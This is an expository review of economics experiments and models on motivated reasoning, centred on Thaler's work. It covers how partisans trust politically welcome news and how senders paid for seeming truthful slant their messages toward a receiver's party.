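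In the model that weighs accuracy against comfort, the gap between the two ratings equals λ, so the average λ here is about 0.09, less than a third of the value in the newspaper example. A Bayesian would show the same gap if someone who is right about 55 percent of the time added a hint to each message, and the hint always favored the welcome answer. Good evidence would easily outweigh such a hint, and Thaler expects that precise information would bring partisans closer together. The bias also cost participants very little, because their pay depended on the same accuracy score as in the model, and moving a rating 4.5 percentage points away from 50 percent lowers that score by only 0.2 points out of 100.

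Unequal weights on good and bad evidence can't by themselves explain the 9 points, because these messages gave people no evidence to weigh. People seem to add something of their own to the message, as Thaler's model assumes.

### Trusting the false source more

Participants trusted Fake News more than True News by 6.0 points, even though they couldn't tell which was which. This follows from how they had formed their guesses. Suppose a Democrat guesses 48 for the murder rate, perhaps because he has spent years interpreting news in line with his hopes, and the correct answer is 53. True News reports that the rate is higher than he guessed, which he does not want to hear, while Fake News reports that it is lower. On neutral questions, participants did not trust Fake News more.

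Half the participants could change their guess after reading the message. They were more likely to follow it when it suited their party, but this difference disappeared once Thaler accounted for how much they trusted the message. They were also more likely to follow a message that moved them away from the average guess than one that moved them toward it. Messages that contained no information therefore pushed people's beliefs further apart.

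The other half said how much they would pay for a message. They were willing to pay, and they valued messages on political topics at least as much as those on neutral ones. Thaler takes this as a sign that people believed the messages were informative and did not expect to distort them. If so, these receivers are more like those in Brunnermeier and Parker's model, who do not know that they are biased, than those in Bénabou and Tirole's, who correct for their bias.

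### Could something else explain the gap?

The design depends on people reporting their true medians. Many may not fully understand what a median is and might report something like an average instead. This would matter if their beliefs were lopsided, for example if someone thought the murder rate was probably about 50 but might be 100. But the effect was just as large when a participant's guess was exactly halfway between his upper and lower bounds. Participants also could not plan ahead on the first question, because they did not yet know they would have to rate a message. They did no better or worse on it than on later questions.

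The name "Fake News" could also have confused people. If a participant thought Fake News sent random messages, he should still have rated the two messages the same. But if he thought it was biased against his party, he would have had a good reason to distrust unwelcome messages. He should then also have learned more from a welcome message, even one he thought was probably fake, because a biased source would rarely send it. Thaler did not find this pattern in how people changed their guesses, though the data were too imprecise to rule out that some people thought this way.

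A harder objection is that people may have given answers that supported their party without believing them. Thaler replies that someone who did this would already have given a partisan first guess, and would have had no reason to move it further in the same direction. People in the original experiment did move their guesses further. But when he repeated the experiment a year later, the difference was less than a third as large and not quite statistically significant, so the evidence for this reply is weaker than the evidence for the main result.

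The main result held up better in Thaler's preregistered replication with 982 partisans. The gap in trust was 7.1 points on questions with the original wording and 3.5 points on new or reworded ones. The effect was no longer significant for the individual topics of crime under Obama, mathematics grades and the politics of journalists. The bias seems to be real, but its size depends on the question. Mechanical Turk participants are also not typical Americans, and more than two thirds of these partisans were Democrats.

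### Good for whom?

People of any party like to hear that fewer children are dying. If liking the news were enough to distort beliefs, they would trust it too much. Thaler (2022) tested this with the same design in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*. The topics included the five-year survival rate for children with a type of leukemia, infant mortality, other people's happiness, global poverty and deaths in armed conflict.

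Five more topics were political as well as cheerful or gloomy. Thaler varied whether the cheerful answer favored a participant's party, so that he could measure the effects of cheerfulness and party separately. For instance, high wage growth is good news for everyone, but a Republican might not enjoy hearing that it happened under Obama.

In 5,692 ratings, 1,521 people trusted cheerful news no more than gloomy news. The difference was 0.2 points in favor of gloomy news (standard error 0.7), so an effect of even 2 points in either direction is unlikely. Trust was 5.3 points higher for news that suited a participant's party and 8.5 points higher for news that they had done better than expected on the quiz, though the second estimate is much less precise. The party estimate is not fully independent of the replication of *The Fake News Effect*, because the larger of the two experiments appears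 to have used the same participants.

The average of zero does not appear to hide a mixture of optimists and pessimists. People whose first guesses were too hopeful did not go on to trust good news more, and people whose first guesses were too gloomy did not trust bad news more. By contrast, people with overly partisan guesses did trust news that suited their party more. The one clear exception to the zero average was the question on global poverty, where people trusted bad news 11 points more than good. Thaler suggests that this question may also have made people compare themselves with others or think about politics.

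To check whether people cared about these topics, Thaler asked a new group if people are happier when they hear that the world is a better place for others, and 69 percent thought so. But when he asked another group which way people distort such news, 36 percent expected a bias toward good news, 30 percent toward bad news and 34 percent neither. For political news, 65 percent expected people to favor their own party. Most people therefore seem to know that partisans are biased, but do not expect people in general to be biased toward good news.

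Thaler concludes that motivated beliefs benefit people mainly through their self-image, behavior or standing with others. This fits Bénabou and Tirole's account better than one in which people believe whatever makes them happy. But the experiment is a weak test of wishful thinking as Caplin and Leahy describe it. Their receiver anticipates his own future, which the survival rate of other people's children usually doesn't affect. A parent whose child had just received the diagnosis might read the same message differently. The messages also contained no evidence, so the experiment could not detect whether people give real evidence more weight when it is good news.

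For now, it is safest to take "good news" to mean news that favors the receiver's party or his view of himself. A sender who knows only that a message is pleasant can't tell whether the receiver will trust it too much.

### Harder questions and abler readers

*Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated* (Cefala, Kartal and colleagues, 2026) combines a simple model with a survey experiment on politicized topics. People with higher cognitive ability were better at telling true news from false, and in particular at giving correct answers that went against their own positions. On some topics, however, higher ability made motivated reasoning worse.

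This conclusion is more cautious than the researchers' earlier one. In *Sorting fact from fiction in a complex world*, a preliminary version with participants in Austria, Germany and the United Kingdom, Cefala, Kartal and colleagues described the benefit of cognitive ability as immune to motivated reasoning. The difference appeared when they looked at each topic separately.

An earlier talk, also called *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, covered news items about immigration, inequality, climate change and science. People were less willing to accept true items that conflicted with their identity, and motivated reasoning and overconfidence both limited how far they changed their minds after a fact-check. These items are closer to ordinary news than Thaler's messages, but unlike his, they do not control for differences in priors. A person may reject an inconvenient truth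 because of information they had before reading it.

The 2026 version also found more motivated reasoning on more complex topics. This fits Kunda's argument that people need a justification for what they want to believe, because an able reader can find more material for one in a complicated question.

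## When a sender wants to be believed

Nobody wrote the messages in *The Fake News Effect*, so nobody stood to gain if participants trusted them. A commentator usually gains from being trusted, because readers who trust her column are more likely to share it and to come back for the next one. Some platforms also rate their users. Facebook let users report news as false from 2015, and by 2018 it had begun to give them credibility scores. In *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*, Thaler asks what a sender will write if she likes telling the truth and also wants to look truthful. These two wishes may conflict if her reader is a motivated reasoner.

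### The game

In the 2023 version of Thaler's model, the commentator knows whether the crime rate is below or above 213, and writes "lower" or "higher". The reader, who hopes for a low rate, then gives a rating, a, of how likely she is to have told the truth. She gains γ (gamma) times a, plus τ (tau) if she told the truth.

Suppose first that the reader is a Bayesian and expects the truth. He gives either message a rating of 1. The truth then earns the sender τ + γ and a lie earns her γ, so she tells the truth, and he is right to expect it. This truthful equilibrium exists for any τ above zero, whatever the reader believed beforehand. Even a reader who was 95 percent sure of a low rate will accept "higher" from a sender who knows the answer and reports it, so strong priors alone do not give her a reason to lie.

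There can also be a pooling equilibrium in which she writes "lower" in every state. If π is his prior that the rate is low, he rates "lower" at π, since it is true only when the rate is low. When the rate is high, lying earns her γπ, while telling the truth would earn her τ plus γ times his rating of "higher". She therefore keeps lying only if he would rate "higher" at π − τ/γ or less. If π is 0.5, τ is 0.1 and γ is 1, that limit is 0.4, so the equilibrium requires him to think that a commentator who unexpectedly wrote "higher" was probably lying.

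This suspicion is hard to justify, because a commentator always has more reason to write "higher" when it is true. One who knows that the rate is high gains τ by writing it, while one who knows that the rate is low gives up τ. Thaler does not use this kind of argument to rule out equilibria. For a Bayesian reader this matters little, because the truthful equilibrium is always available and gives both parties the most they can get.

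### When honesty stops paying

A motivated reader raises his rating by λ/2 after good news and lowers it by λ/2 after bad news. If he expects the truth, both ratings start at 1, the maximum. His rating of the good news, "lower", therefore stays at 1, but his rating of the bad news, "higher", falls to 1 − λ/2.

When the rate is low, the commentator has no conflict, since the true message is also the one he likes. When the rate is high, her options are worth

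"higher" (true): τ + γ(1 − λ/2)

"lower" (false): γ

The truth is at least as good as the lie if τ ≥ γλ/2, or

τ/γ ≥ λ/2

The sender cannot see the reader's λ, so she uses her own estimate, λ_S. The truthful equilibrium holds only if τ/γ is at least λ_S/2. If she estimates his bias at 0.3 and γ is 1, the value she places on honesty, τ, must be at least 0.15. Telling the truth gives her 0.2 + 0.85 = 1.05 when τ is 0.2, so she tells it, but only 0.95 when τ is 0.1, so she does better to lie.

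This result depends on Thaler's formula, under which the reader discounts even conclusive bad news. An honest commentator who knew the answer would get a rating of 1 for both messages if the reader merely gave bad news too little weight, or was Caplin and Leahy's wishful thinker. The commentator would then stay honest however strong the bias.

But most commentators are sometimes wrong. Suppose she is right four times in five, the reader knows this, and she gains τ for reporting what she found. With an even prior, the readers compared earlier would rate her two messages as follows:

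| Reader | Rating of "lower" | Rating of "higher" | Smallest τ/γ that keeps her honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Accuracy against comfort, λ = 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Unequal weights, 0.6 on bad news | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Wishful thinking, odds multiplied by 2.72 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.32 |

The sender now has a reason to lie to all three biased readers. Under Thaler's formula, the temptation doubles from λ/2 to λ because the reader's rating of good news now has room to rise. The basic conflict therefore doesn't depend on which formula is used, but the exact threshold does.

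### When he does not know how she sees him

If the reader knew that the commentator had stopped telling the truth, he could discount what she wrote, but in Thaler's most interesting case he doesn't know. Psychologists, including Emily Pronin and her colleagues, have found that people tend to think they are less biased than others, a tendency they call the bias blind spot. Thaler therefore sets the reader's estimate of his own bias, λ_R, below the commentator's estimate of it, λ_S. The reader expects the commentator to share his estimate, and she knows that he expects this.

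When τ/γ lies between λ_R/2 and λ_S/2, the reader expects the commentator to tell the truth, because he assumes she believes his bias is λ_R. In fact she believes it is λ_S, and writes "lower" whatever the rate is. Thaler calls this a motivated equilibrium, in which each responds as well as possible given their beliefs about the other. It is not an equilibrium in the ordinary sense, because the reader is wrong about what the commentator does.

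For example, suppose the receiver's prior is 0.5, τ is 0.1, γ is 1, λ_S is 0.3 and λ_R is 0.1. If the rate is high, the sender and receiver calculate the sender's payoffs differently.

| Her message when the rate is high | What he thinks she expects | What she expects |
|---|---|---|
| "higher" (true) | 0.1 + 0.95 = 1.05 | 0.1 + 0.85 = 0.95 |
| "lower" (false) | 1 | 1 |

The receiver concludes that the sender will tell the truth, so when he reads "lower" he rates it as certainly true. But the sender writes "lower" every time, so the message carries no information.

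The reader's accuracy score is 1 when the rate is low and 0 when it is high, for an average of 0.5. If he had ignored the column and answered 0.5, he would have scored 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 either way. Even with the comfort he gets from good news included, at λ = 0.1, his total is only 0.6, compared with 0.8 if he had ignored the column. For any prior π, the column lowers his average accuracy score by (1 − π)², the square of the probability he originally gave to bad news. A reader who was already 80 percent sure of a low rate would lose only 0.04.

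Very little of this harm comes from the reader's own bias. Suppose he is right that his λ is 0.1. With an honest commentator, he would rate "lower" at 1 and "higher" at 0.95, and his average score would be 0.999. Even an unbiased reader would be fooled in the same way if the commentator took him for a partisan and he did not realize it. The commentator also loses by thinking this reader is more biased than he is, because she settles for 1 when telling him the truth about a high rate would have earned her 1.05.

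Thaler illustrates the model with values from his experiments, setting the reader's estimate of his own bias (λ_R) at 0.114 and the commentator's estimate of it (λ_S) at 0.30. The commentator can then be honest in equilibrium as long as the reader's full trust is worth no more than 6.7 times as much to her as telling the truth. Between 6.7 and 17.5 times, the reader can still expect honesty while she always sends good news. Above 17.5, he no longer expects honesty, because even a commentator who shared his estimate of his bias would not tell the truth. If both had put his bias at 0.114, honesty would have been possible up to 17.5.

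### Three predictions

The most surprising of Thaler's three predictions from the motivated equilibrium is that rewarding a sender for seeming truthful can make her less truthful without making the receiver more wary. With τ at 0.1 and the biases in the example, a commentator tells the truth if she gets nothing for the reader's rating of her. If that reward, γ, rises to anything between 0.67 and 2, she always writes "lower", and the reader keeps rating her as before.

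He also predicts that the sender's lies will all be good news, even though the receiver trusts good news more than bad. In the example, "lower" is false half the time, while "higher" would be true if she ever wrote it.

Finally, a sender with nothing to gain from the rating should ignore the receiver's bias. This prediction helps to show whether senders are being strategic or kind, because kind commentators would tell partisans what they wanted to hear whether or not anyone rewarded them for a good rating.

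### What the result rests on

Thaler gives each party a single figure for λ, where a real person would have a range of guesses, so the reader in this model has no doubts about how the commentator sees him. Uncertainty on the commentator's side would change little, because her payoff rises in proportion to the rating she expects, so only her average guess matters. The reader's uncertainty would matter more. Suppose he thinks there is a one in five chance that she puts his bias at 0.3 and always writes "lower". In 100 cases he then expects 50 true "lowers" and 10 false ones, so he gives "lower" an 83 percent chance of being true. He adds 0.05 for comfort and rates it at 0.88. A modest suspicion therefore ends his certainty, but he is still much too trusting.

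The assumption that he projects his own self-image onto her may be harder to defend. A partisan can think himself fair-minded and still know that journalists consider people like him biased. Thaler mentions an alternative in which both parties reason from her estimate of his bias. With λ_S at 0.3 and τ/γ at 0.1, the reader could then no longer expect the truth, but he might still learn something. Suppose she lies in a quarter of the cases in which the rate is high. In 100 cases she writes "lower" truthfully 50 times and falsely 12.5 times, so it is true 80 percent of the time. She expects him to add 0.15 and rate it at 0.95. If she writes "higher", she expects a rating of 0.85 plus 0.1 for her honesty, also 0.95, so she has no reason to lie more or less often. A Bayesian who read her column would guess correctly 87.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent in the motivated equilibrium.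 Knowing how biased she thinks he is therefore protects the reader, even if she is wrong.

Pooling is also possible with these numbers, and in general the model has too many equilibria to give a firm forecast. Thaler lists six kinds in which the sender does not randomize. In the original example, the commentator could always write "lower" to a reader who knows she does this and rates the message at 0.55. She could even always write "higher" to a reader who hopes for a low rate, provided he would rate an unexpected "lower" at 0.25 or less. Thaler concentrates on the equilibrium in which the reader expects honesty, because Thaler finds it psychologically plausible. That is reasonable, but it means that his three predictions do not follow from the game alone.

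The sender and receiver also meet only once. If high and low rates are equally common, an honest commentator would write "lower" ten times in a row only about once in a thousand sets of ten, so a regular reader might eventually notice that a commentator was dishonest. Thaler thinks repeated meetings would teach receivers about their senders but would also give senders a continuing reason to please them, so the overall effect could go either way.

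A sender may also doubt that she can lie convincingly. In the experiments in *Why Don't People Lie More?* (Gneezy and Serra-Garcia, 2025), people recorded true and false video messages about news events and wrongly expected viewers to find the true ones more believable. Most told the truth when their task was to persuade, even if they had an incentive to lie. Thaler's commentator expects a false "lower" to get the same rating as a true one. If she expected lying to lower her rating by 0.1, then in the example a lie would earn 0.9 and the truth 0.95, so she would tell the truth. This doubt seems more likely to restrain someone speaking on camera than someone choosing between two written sentences.

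### Pandering to readers who have no motive

Senders may tell people what they want to hear even when those people are perfect Bayesians, so pandering alone is not evidence that senders expect motivated reasoning.

In December 2003, American troops fought a battle in the Iraqi city of Samarra. Fox News opened its report with the number of Iraqis killed, while Al Jazeera's English site stressed that the only bodies in the hospital were those of civilians. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) shows how such differences could arise when outlets want a reputation for accuracy and readers want only the truth. Readers do not know how accurate each outlet is. Inaccurate outlets contradict the truth more often, so a reader who is fairly sure of something will take a report that contradicts it as a sign that the outlet is inaccurate.

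Suppose the newspaper reader no longer cares what the crime rate is, but thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it is low. An excellent newspaper always finds the right answer, and an ordinary one finds it four times in five. If both report honestly, the excellent paper will write "lower" 60 percent of the time and the ordinary one 56 percent. "Lower" is therefore a slight sign of quality. If half of all papers are excellent, reading "lower" raises the reader's estimate of the chance that his paper is excellent from 50 to 52 percent, while reading "higher" reduces it to 48.

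An ordinary paper that finds a high rate therefore has a reason to write "lower". If the reader never learns the truth, the paper will change one in eleven of its "higher" findings, just enough to report "lower" 60 percent of the time, as the excellent paper does. For a reader who starts at 75 percent, it will change two in seven. The reports remain useful, but less so than honest ones, and Gentzkow and Shapiro show that everyone may be worse off as a result.

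The outcome differs from Thaler's because the reader doubts the source's competence. Thaler's commentator always knows the answer, and a Bayesian who trusts her honesty has no reason to let his prior influence his view of her. Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that their account fits many findings that look like bias. In one survey, nearly 30 percent of conservatives but less than 15 percent of liberals said they could believe all or most of what Fox said. For National Public Radio, it was under 20 percent of conservatives and over 35 percent of liberals.

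In this model, papers slant their reports less when readers are likely to learn the truth. If the reader is certain to learn the real rate, an ordinary paper does best to report whatever it thinks most likely, since a mistake will show that it is not excellent. A separately owned rival can have the same effect by exposing false reports. As evidence, Gentzkow and Shapiro note that weather reports show little bias and that local sports columnists do not unduly favor the home team when predicting results.

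Senders may also distort their advice because they want to seem unbiased, rather than competent. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) imagines a social scientist who advises a policy maker on affirmative action. She is not racist, but she has concluded that the policy is a bad way to fight racism. A racist adviser would also oppose it, so saying what she thinks would make the policy maker more likely to suspect her of racism. Because she wants him to listen to her later on other questions, she has a reason to recommend a policy she thinks is mistaken.

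Suppose, for example, that half of all advisers are unbiased and that their information is right three times in four. The biased half always oppose the policy. If the policy is bad, 37.5 of every 100 advisers will be unbiased opponents on average, and another 50 will be biased opponents. So even when the policy turns out to be bad, the chance that an adviser who opposed it is unbiased falls from 50 percent to 43 percent. If the policy turns out to be good, that chance falls to 20 percent. An adviser who recommends the policy is certainly unbiased, whether or not the policy works.

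As honest advisers give in to this pressure, biased advisers make up a larger share of those who oppose the policy, so the policy maker gives less weight to opposition. Biased advisers then gain less from opposing the policy, and they begin to recommend it too. Morris proves that if future decisions matter enough compared with the present one, this process ends with advice that carries no information, so advisers who want to show that they are unbiased can no longer do so through their advice. He adds that an adviser who also liked telling the truth for its own sake, as Thaler's commentator does, would find it easier to show that she is unbiased. The pressure can also have benefits, such as making biased advisers more moderate and helping the policy maker recognize them.

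Braghieri (2024), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, found signs of such pressure among college students, who reported different attitudes on sensitive topics in public and in private. According to Orlando's *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, their public statements were 30 to 50 percent less informative than their private ones. In an earlier draft, Braghieri (2021) adds that more information is lost when the audience partly fails to allow for the pressure. The same failure makes Thaler's reader easy to mislead.

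### Telling the explanations apart

One way to find out whether a sender wants to seem competent or fears seeming biased is to tell the sender that the receiver will soon learn the truth. Gentzkow and Shapiro's newspaper, which wants to seem competent, would then become honest. Morris's adviser, who fears seeming biased, might not, because the receiver in that model always learns the truth, and an adviser who was right can still seem biased.

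A researcher can test whether a sender is responding to motivated reasoning by showing her two receivers from different parties who have the same prior. If she only wants to agree with what receivers already believe, she should send both the same message, so their priors can't explain why she would send each one the news that suits his party.

A sender might still avoid unwelcome news because she is afraid of seeming biased. A Republican receiver may suspect a commentator of being hostile to his party, even if he is a perfect Bayesian. To exclude this explanation, the researcher can use computer messages about the receiver's own median guess, as in *The Fake News Effect*, and let the sender bet on which message he will trust. The receiver has no reason to wonder about the computer's politics, so a sender who still bets on the news that suits the receiver's party must expect the party itself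 to affect how he reads it.

Receivers' average beliefs would provide another test. As Morris notes, a Bayesian's beliefs average to his prior whatever the adviser does, so although her fear for her reputation can leave him uninformed, it cannot make him too hopeful on average. The same is true of Gentzkow and Shapiro's readers. In Thaler's motivated equilibrium, the reader is certain every time he opens the newspaper that the rate is low, although it is low only half the time.

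## Experiments on senders who know their audience's politics

In 2021 Thaler ran two online experiments to test whether senders expect motivated reasoning and lie because of it. In one, senders wrote to receivers whose party they often knew. In the other, they bet on which of a computer's messages a receiver would believe. Both show how senders treat a Democrat and a Republican who start from the same belief.

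### Writing to a partisan

For the main experiment, Thaler used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, to recruit 750 Americans who regularly used social media. Half were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and half were Republicans or leaned Republican. He made 375 of them senders and 375 receivers.

One question was the Texas comparison. The receiver first gave the percent chance, in steps of ten, that the violent felony rate for undocumented immigrants was above 213. The average answer was 56 percent among Republicans and 35 percent among Democrats. The sender learned the correct answer and chose whether to write that the rate was greater or less than 213. The receiver then rated how likely each message was to be true if the sender had chosen it.

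The sender chose a message for each of the eleven priors the receiver could have stated, without seeing his actual prior, and only her choice for that prior counted. This design, called the strategy method, let Thaler compare messages to Democrats and Republicans who were equally sure of the answer. In about a third of cases, Thaler did not tell the sender which party the receiver supported.

Some participants saw the number 90 instead of 213. The true rate is 96.2, so the correct answer to that version is "greater", which suits Republicans, while the correct answer to the original version suits Democrats.

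At the end of the experiment, Thaler drew ten participants, who each won either $10 or $100. For each of them, one randomly chosen response set the chance of winning $100. For a third of the senders, this chance equaled the receiver's rating of the message, so a sender whose message was rated 80 percent likely to be true had an 80 percent chance of winning $100. Another third earned nothing from their messages, and the rest competed under different rules. Everyone practiced both roles, and receivers knew what their sender stood to gain.

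Paid senders chose the false message 7.1 percentage points more often when it suited the receiver's party than when the truth did (standard error 3.2). Thaler held the receiver's prior fixed, so senders were not simply agreeing with what the receiver already believed. Among unpaid senders, the difference was only 0.5 points (standard error 3.2). Paid senders also lied 7.2 points more often when the falsehood suited the receiver's party than when they did not know the party. Knowing the party therefore seems to have made paid senders lie more when the truth didn't suit it, without making them more honest when the truth did.

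Paid senders also responded to receivers' priors. They were 25 percentage points more likely to lie to a receiver who was certain of the wrong answer than to one certain of the right answer. Changing the receiver's party had about the same effect as moving the receiver's prior by 29 percentage points. In Thaler's model, a sender need not adjust to the prior of a Bayesian receiver who expects honesty, but the senders in the experiment apparently did not expect receivers to trust them that much.

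Paying senders to seem truthful raised the share of false messages on political questions by 7.3 percentage points (2.6), or about a third. When the falsehood suited the receiver's party, the increase was 10.7 points. Thaler attributes the overall effect to these cases, but the payment also raised the share of false messages on the other political questions by 5.1 points (2.8). That estimate is not quite statistically significant, but it is too large to dismiss. Some of it may reflect senders agreeing with receivers' priors.

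Much of the change came from people who would otherwise have been entirely honest. The share of senders who never chose a false message was 43 percent among those who were unpaid and 21 percent among those who were paid.

These results fit the model's predictions that rewards for seeming truthful can reduce honesty and that senders without such rewards ignore the receiver's bias. They fit the prediction that all lies will be good news much less well. Paid senders chose the false message roughly 33 percent of the time when it suited the receiver's party, but also about 26 percent of the time when the truth suited it. A welcome message was therefore true about 69 percent of the time and an unwelcome one about 72 percent, a small difference in the direction Thaler predicted. Some of the unwelcome lies probably went to receivers whose priors favored them, and others may have been mistakes.

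In four later rounds, senders said whether a quotation from Joe Biden or Donald Trump was accurate. They made one choice per question and could not adjust it to the receiver's prior. The effect of party rose to 21.4 points (4.4) among paid senders and stayed close to zero among unpaid ones. Someone who knows only a reader's party will use it to guess what that reader already believes, so the larger effect may be closer to the one on social media. The questions also differed, so senders' inability to adjust to priors may not explain the whole increase.

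### Receivers who did not allow for the pay

Receivers rated messages from paid senders 0.3 points higher than messages from unpaid senders (1.2), although the paid senders lied 7.3 points more. When the truth was unwelcome to the receiver's party, ratings fell by 1.1 points (1.8) and honesty fell by 10.7 points.

Receivers took the sender's party into account, rating political messages from their own party's supporters 6.0 points more likely to be true. This was reasonable, because senders chose false messages 23 percent of the time for receivers from their own party and 28 percent of the time for others. But receivers made no allowance for the sender's pay. When Thaler asked receivers what influenced senders, those facing paid senders did not give significantly different answers, which suggests that they were not rating paid senders generously out of kindness while thinking less of them.

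However, receivers with paid senders were far from the receiver in Thaler's model who believes whatever he reads. They gave welcome messages an average rating of 60 percent and unwelcome ones 49 percent, while about 70 percent of the messages those senders chose were true. Some doubt was reasonable, because a receiver with a firm prior should distrust one of the two messages. Their mistake was to trust paid and unpaid senders equally.

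The 11.4-point gap between those two ratings is also poor evidence of motivated reasoning. Before reading anything, receivers gave the answer that suited their party an average probability of 58.7 percent. A Bayesian with that prior who expected senders to be honest 70 percent of the time would rate the welcome message at 77 percent and the unwelcome one at 62 percent, a gap of 15 points. When Thaler controls for priors, the gap remains positive but is much smaller.

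Senders expected far more bias than this. Thaler asked them to predict the ratings of receivers whose prior was 50 percent. A Bayesian with that prior would rate the two messages the same if they thought senders were equally honest in both directions, but paid senders predicted a gap of 30 points (3). Thaler concludes that senders would have done better to give more weight to receivers' priors and less to their party.

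These predictions also help explain who lied. Among senders who expected no gap, pay raised lying by about 2 points, which is not distinguishable from zero. The effect grew by about 2 points for each additional 10 points of expected gap. This supports Thaler's explanation, but senders made their predictions after choosing their messages, so some may have been justifying what they had already done.

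A study listed in the AEA RCT Registry and planned for summer 2025 was designed to test whether receivers become more careful when they know how often senders lie. Senders earn a bonus when the receiver gives a particular political answer, and the researchers tell some receivers how often such senders lie.

### Competing to seem more truthful

The remaining third of Thaler's senders earned more if a receiver judged them more truthful than a rival over the whole session. The receiver judged this from the two senders' messages on a single question. These senders chose false messages 2.7 points more often than unpaid senders (3.7), and the receiver's party changed their choices by 1.2 points (2.8). Neither effect was statistically significant.

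Thaler takes this as a sign that senders slant a message to make that message believable, rather than to look honest in general. If he is right, a platform that rates a user's whole record may encourage less pandering than one that rates each post. But the estimates are too imprecise to show whether he is. The first estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 points in lying to a rise of about 10, a range that includes the 7.3 points he found for ordinary ratings.

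### Betting on a computer's message

The main experiment cannot rule out the explanation based on Morris's model, that senders avoid unwelcome news because a partisan may suspect them of hostility to his party. Thaler therefore had other senders bet on messages that a computer had already shown to receivers. He used a simpler version of the median-guess design from *The Fake News Effect* and recruited 50 receivers and 500 senders, again from Prolific.

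Suppose a Democrat and a Republican both give 150 as their median guess for the Texas rate. The computer shows each of them two messages, that the rate is greater than 150 and that it is less. One is true and the other false. Each receiver says which is more likely to be true, or that they are equally likely. A receiver earns 100 points for picking the true message, none for picking the false one, and 55 for calling them equally likely. A Bayesian would expect only 50 points from picking one, so he would call them equally likely.

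The sender sees the guess of 150, learns the correct answer, and chooses one of the two messages. In two thirds of cases she also knows the receiver's party. A paid sender earns 100 points if the receiver thought her message was true, 50 if he called the two messages equally likely, and nothing if he thought the other was true.

The computer has no politics for the receiver to suspect. The sender cannot help, please or mislead the receiver, because he has already answered. She also cannot be responding to a difference in stated beliefs, since the Democrat and the Republican made the same guess.

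The table compares the two experiments. All figures are in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. The effect of party is the increase in false messages when the falsehood, rather than the truth, suits the receiver's party.

| | Writing to receivers | Betting on computer messages |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of party, paid senders | 7.1 (3.2) | 14.5 (4.5) |
| Effect of party, unpaid senders | 0.5 (3.2) | −2.2 (2.8) |
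| Effect of pay, all political questions | 7.3 (2.6) | 7.8 (2.2) |
| Effect of pay when the falsehood suits the receiver's party | 10.7 (3.7) | 16.7 (3.6) |

In the second experiment, senders again favored messages that suited the receiver's party only when they had money at stake. Thaler gives the overall effect of pay as 8.5 points in his introduction and 7.8 in his detailed results, but the difference does not affect his conclusion.

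The receivers showed some bias. They picked the message that suited their party 38.4 percent of the time and the other message 29.2 percent, a difference of 9.1 points (4.2). They gave the Bayesian answer, that both were equally likely, only 32.4 percent of the time. With so few receivers, this is weak evidence by itself, though it agrees with Thaler's much larger study of how people judge computer messages. Many of the answers in both directions were probably noise.

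Senders predicted a difference of 12.5 points (1.4), close to the actual difference among receivers, so they did not clearly overestimate it as senders in the main experiment had. People may find it harder to predict how partisans will treat another person's messages than a computer's. Still, Thaler's explanation of why receivers fail to anticipate lies depends on senders thinking receivers are more biased than receivers think they are, and the evidence that senders overestimate receivers' bias comes mostly from one of his two experiments.

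If the average prediction was right, betting on the welcome message would earn about 56 points and betting on the unwelcome one about 44. A sender who believed this and cared only about points would always bet on the welcome message. The effect of party was much smaller than that. Some senders may have expected no bias, while others may have preferred to choose the truth even though their choice would affect no one else.

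### Paying to know the receiver's party

After six rounds of betting, senders could give up a little of their pay to learn the receiver's party for certain. Otherwise they had an even chance of learning it. Between 56 and 63 percent of senders paid on each political topic. Fewer than half paid on neutral questions, where the party should have been of little use. Some of those who did were probably curious or confused, so the difference between political and neutral questions, 17.7 points (2.7), is a better measure of how much senders valued the information for political messages.

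Senders who bought information about the receiver's party chose false messages more often than those who did not (40.6 percent against 30.1 percent), even in rounds where all senders had access to it. The buyers may have been less honest to begin with. But in earlier rounds Thaler randomized whether senders learned the receiver's party, and paid senders chose false messages 6.5 percentage points more often when they knew it (2.9). Telling writers more about their audience could therefore make their writing less accurate.

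### Small prizes and many choices

Despite the large prizes, a lie that raised a sender's rating on one question from 50 to 80 percent was worth only two or three cents to her on average. It would raise the value of her prize by $27, but only if Thaler drew her as one of the ten winners out of 750 and then drew that question.

These small sums raised lying by a third, and larger ones might raise it further. But lying was also unusually harmless in these experiments, because a deceived receiver lost very little and senders knew that everyone would see the correct answers at the end. A commentator who knows that her readers may act on a false crime figure may value honesty more. The experiments are therefore better evidence about which way senders slant their messages than about how often people lie elsewhere.

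The strategy method could also affect the results, because a sender who sees eleven possible priors on a page may feel that she ought to vary her answers and may think less carefully about each. But unpaid senders saw the same choices and did not vary their messages with the receiver's party. Results were also similar when Thaler used only the messages for receivers who started at 50 percent. The effect was larger in the later rounds of the main experiment, where senders made one choice per question.

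Unpaid senders are an imperfect benchmark for honesty, since they chose the false message 21 percent of the time in the main experiment and 24 percent in the second. Some of these choices must have been errors, but many supported the sender's own party. Unpaid senders chose the false message more often when it favored their party, by 5.3 points (2.1) in the main experiment and 19.0 points (2.9) in the second. When senders in the second experiment had money at stake, this effect fell to 7.0 points (3.9). Pay apparently led some senders to stop favoring their own side and start favoring the receiver's, so the overall rise in lying understates how much they adapted to their audience.

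Receivers may also have misreported what they believed. Thaler used a version of the binarized scoring rule, which rewards accurate probabilities with a better chance of a fixed prize. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, shows that explaining this rule to people makes their reports less truthful. In a related working paper, *Belief Elicitation*, only 15 percent of participants consistently reported a probability they already knew, and the false reports were too cautious.

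If senders suspected that receivers' stated priors were inaccurate, they might have used party to guess what receivers really thought. Thaler calculates that this could explain the whole effect only if senders believed that a Democrat and a Republican who stated the same prior really differed by 29 points on average. Cautious or rounded answers seem unlikely to create so large a gap, but they could explain part of the effect. Senders may also have expected partisans to give ratings out of party loyalty that they did not believe. Senders would then have been adapting to what they expected receivers to say, which may be what matters to someone seeking likes on social media.

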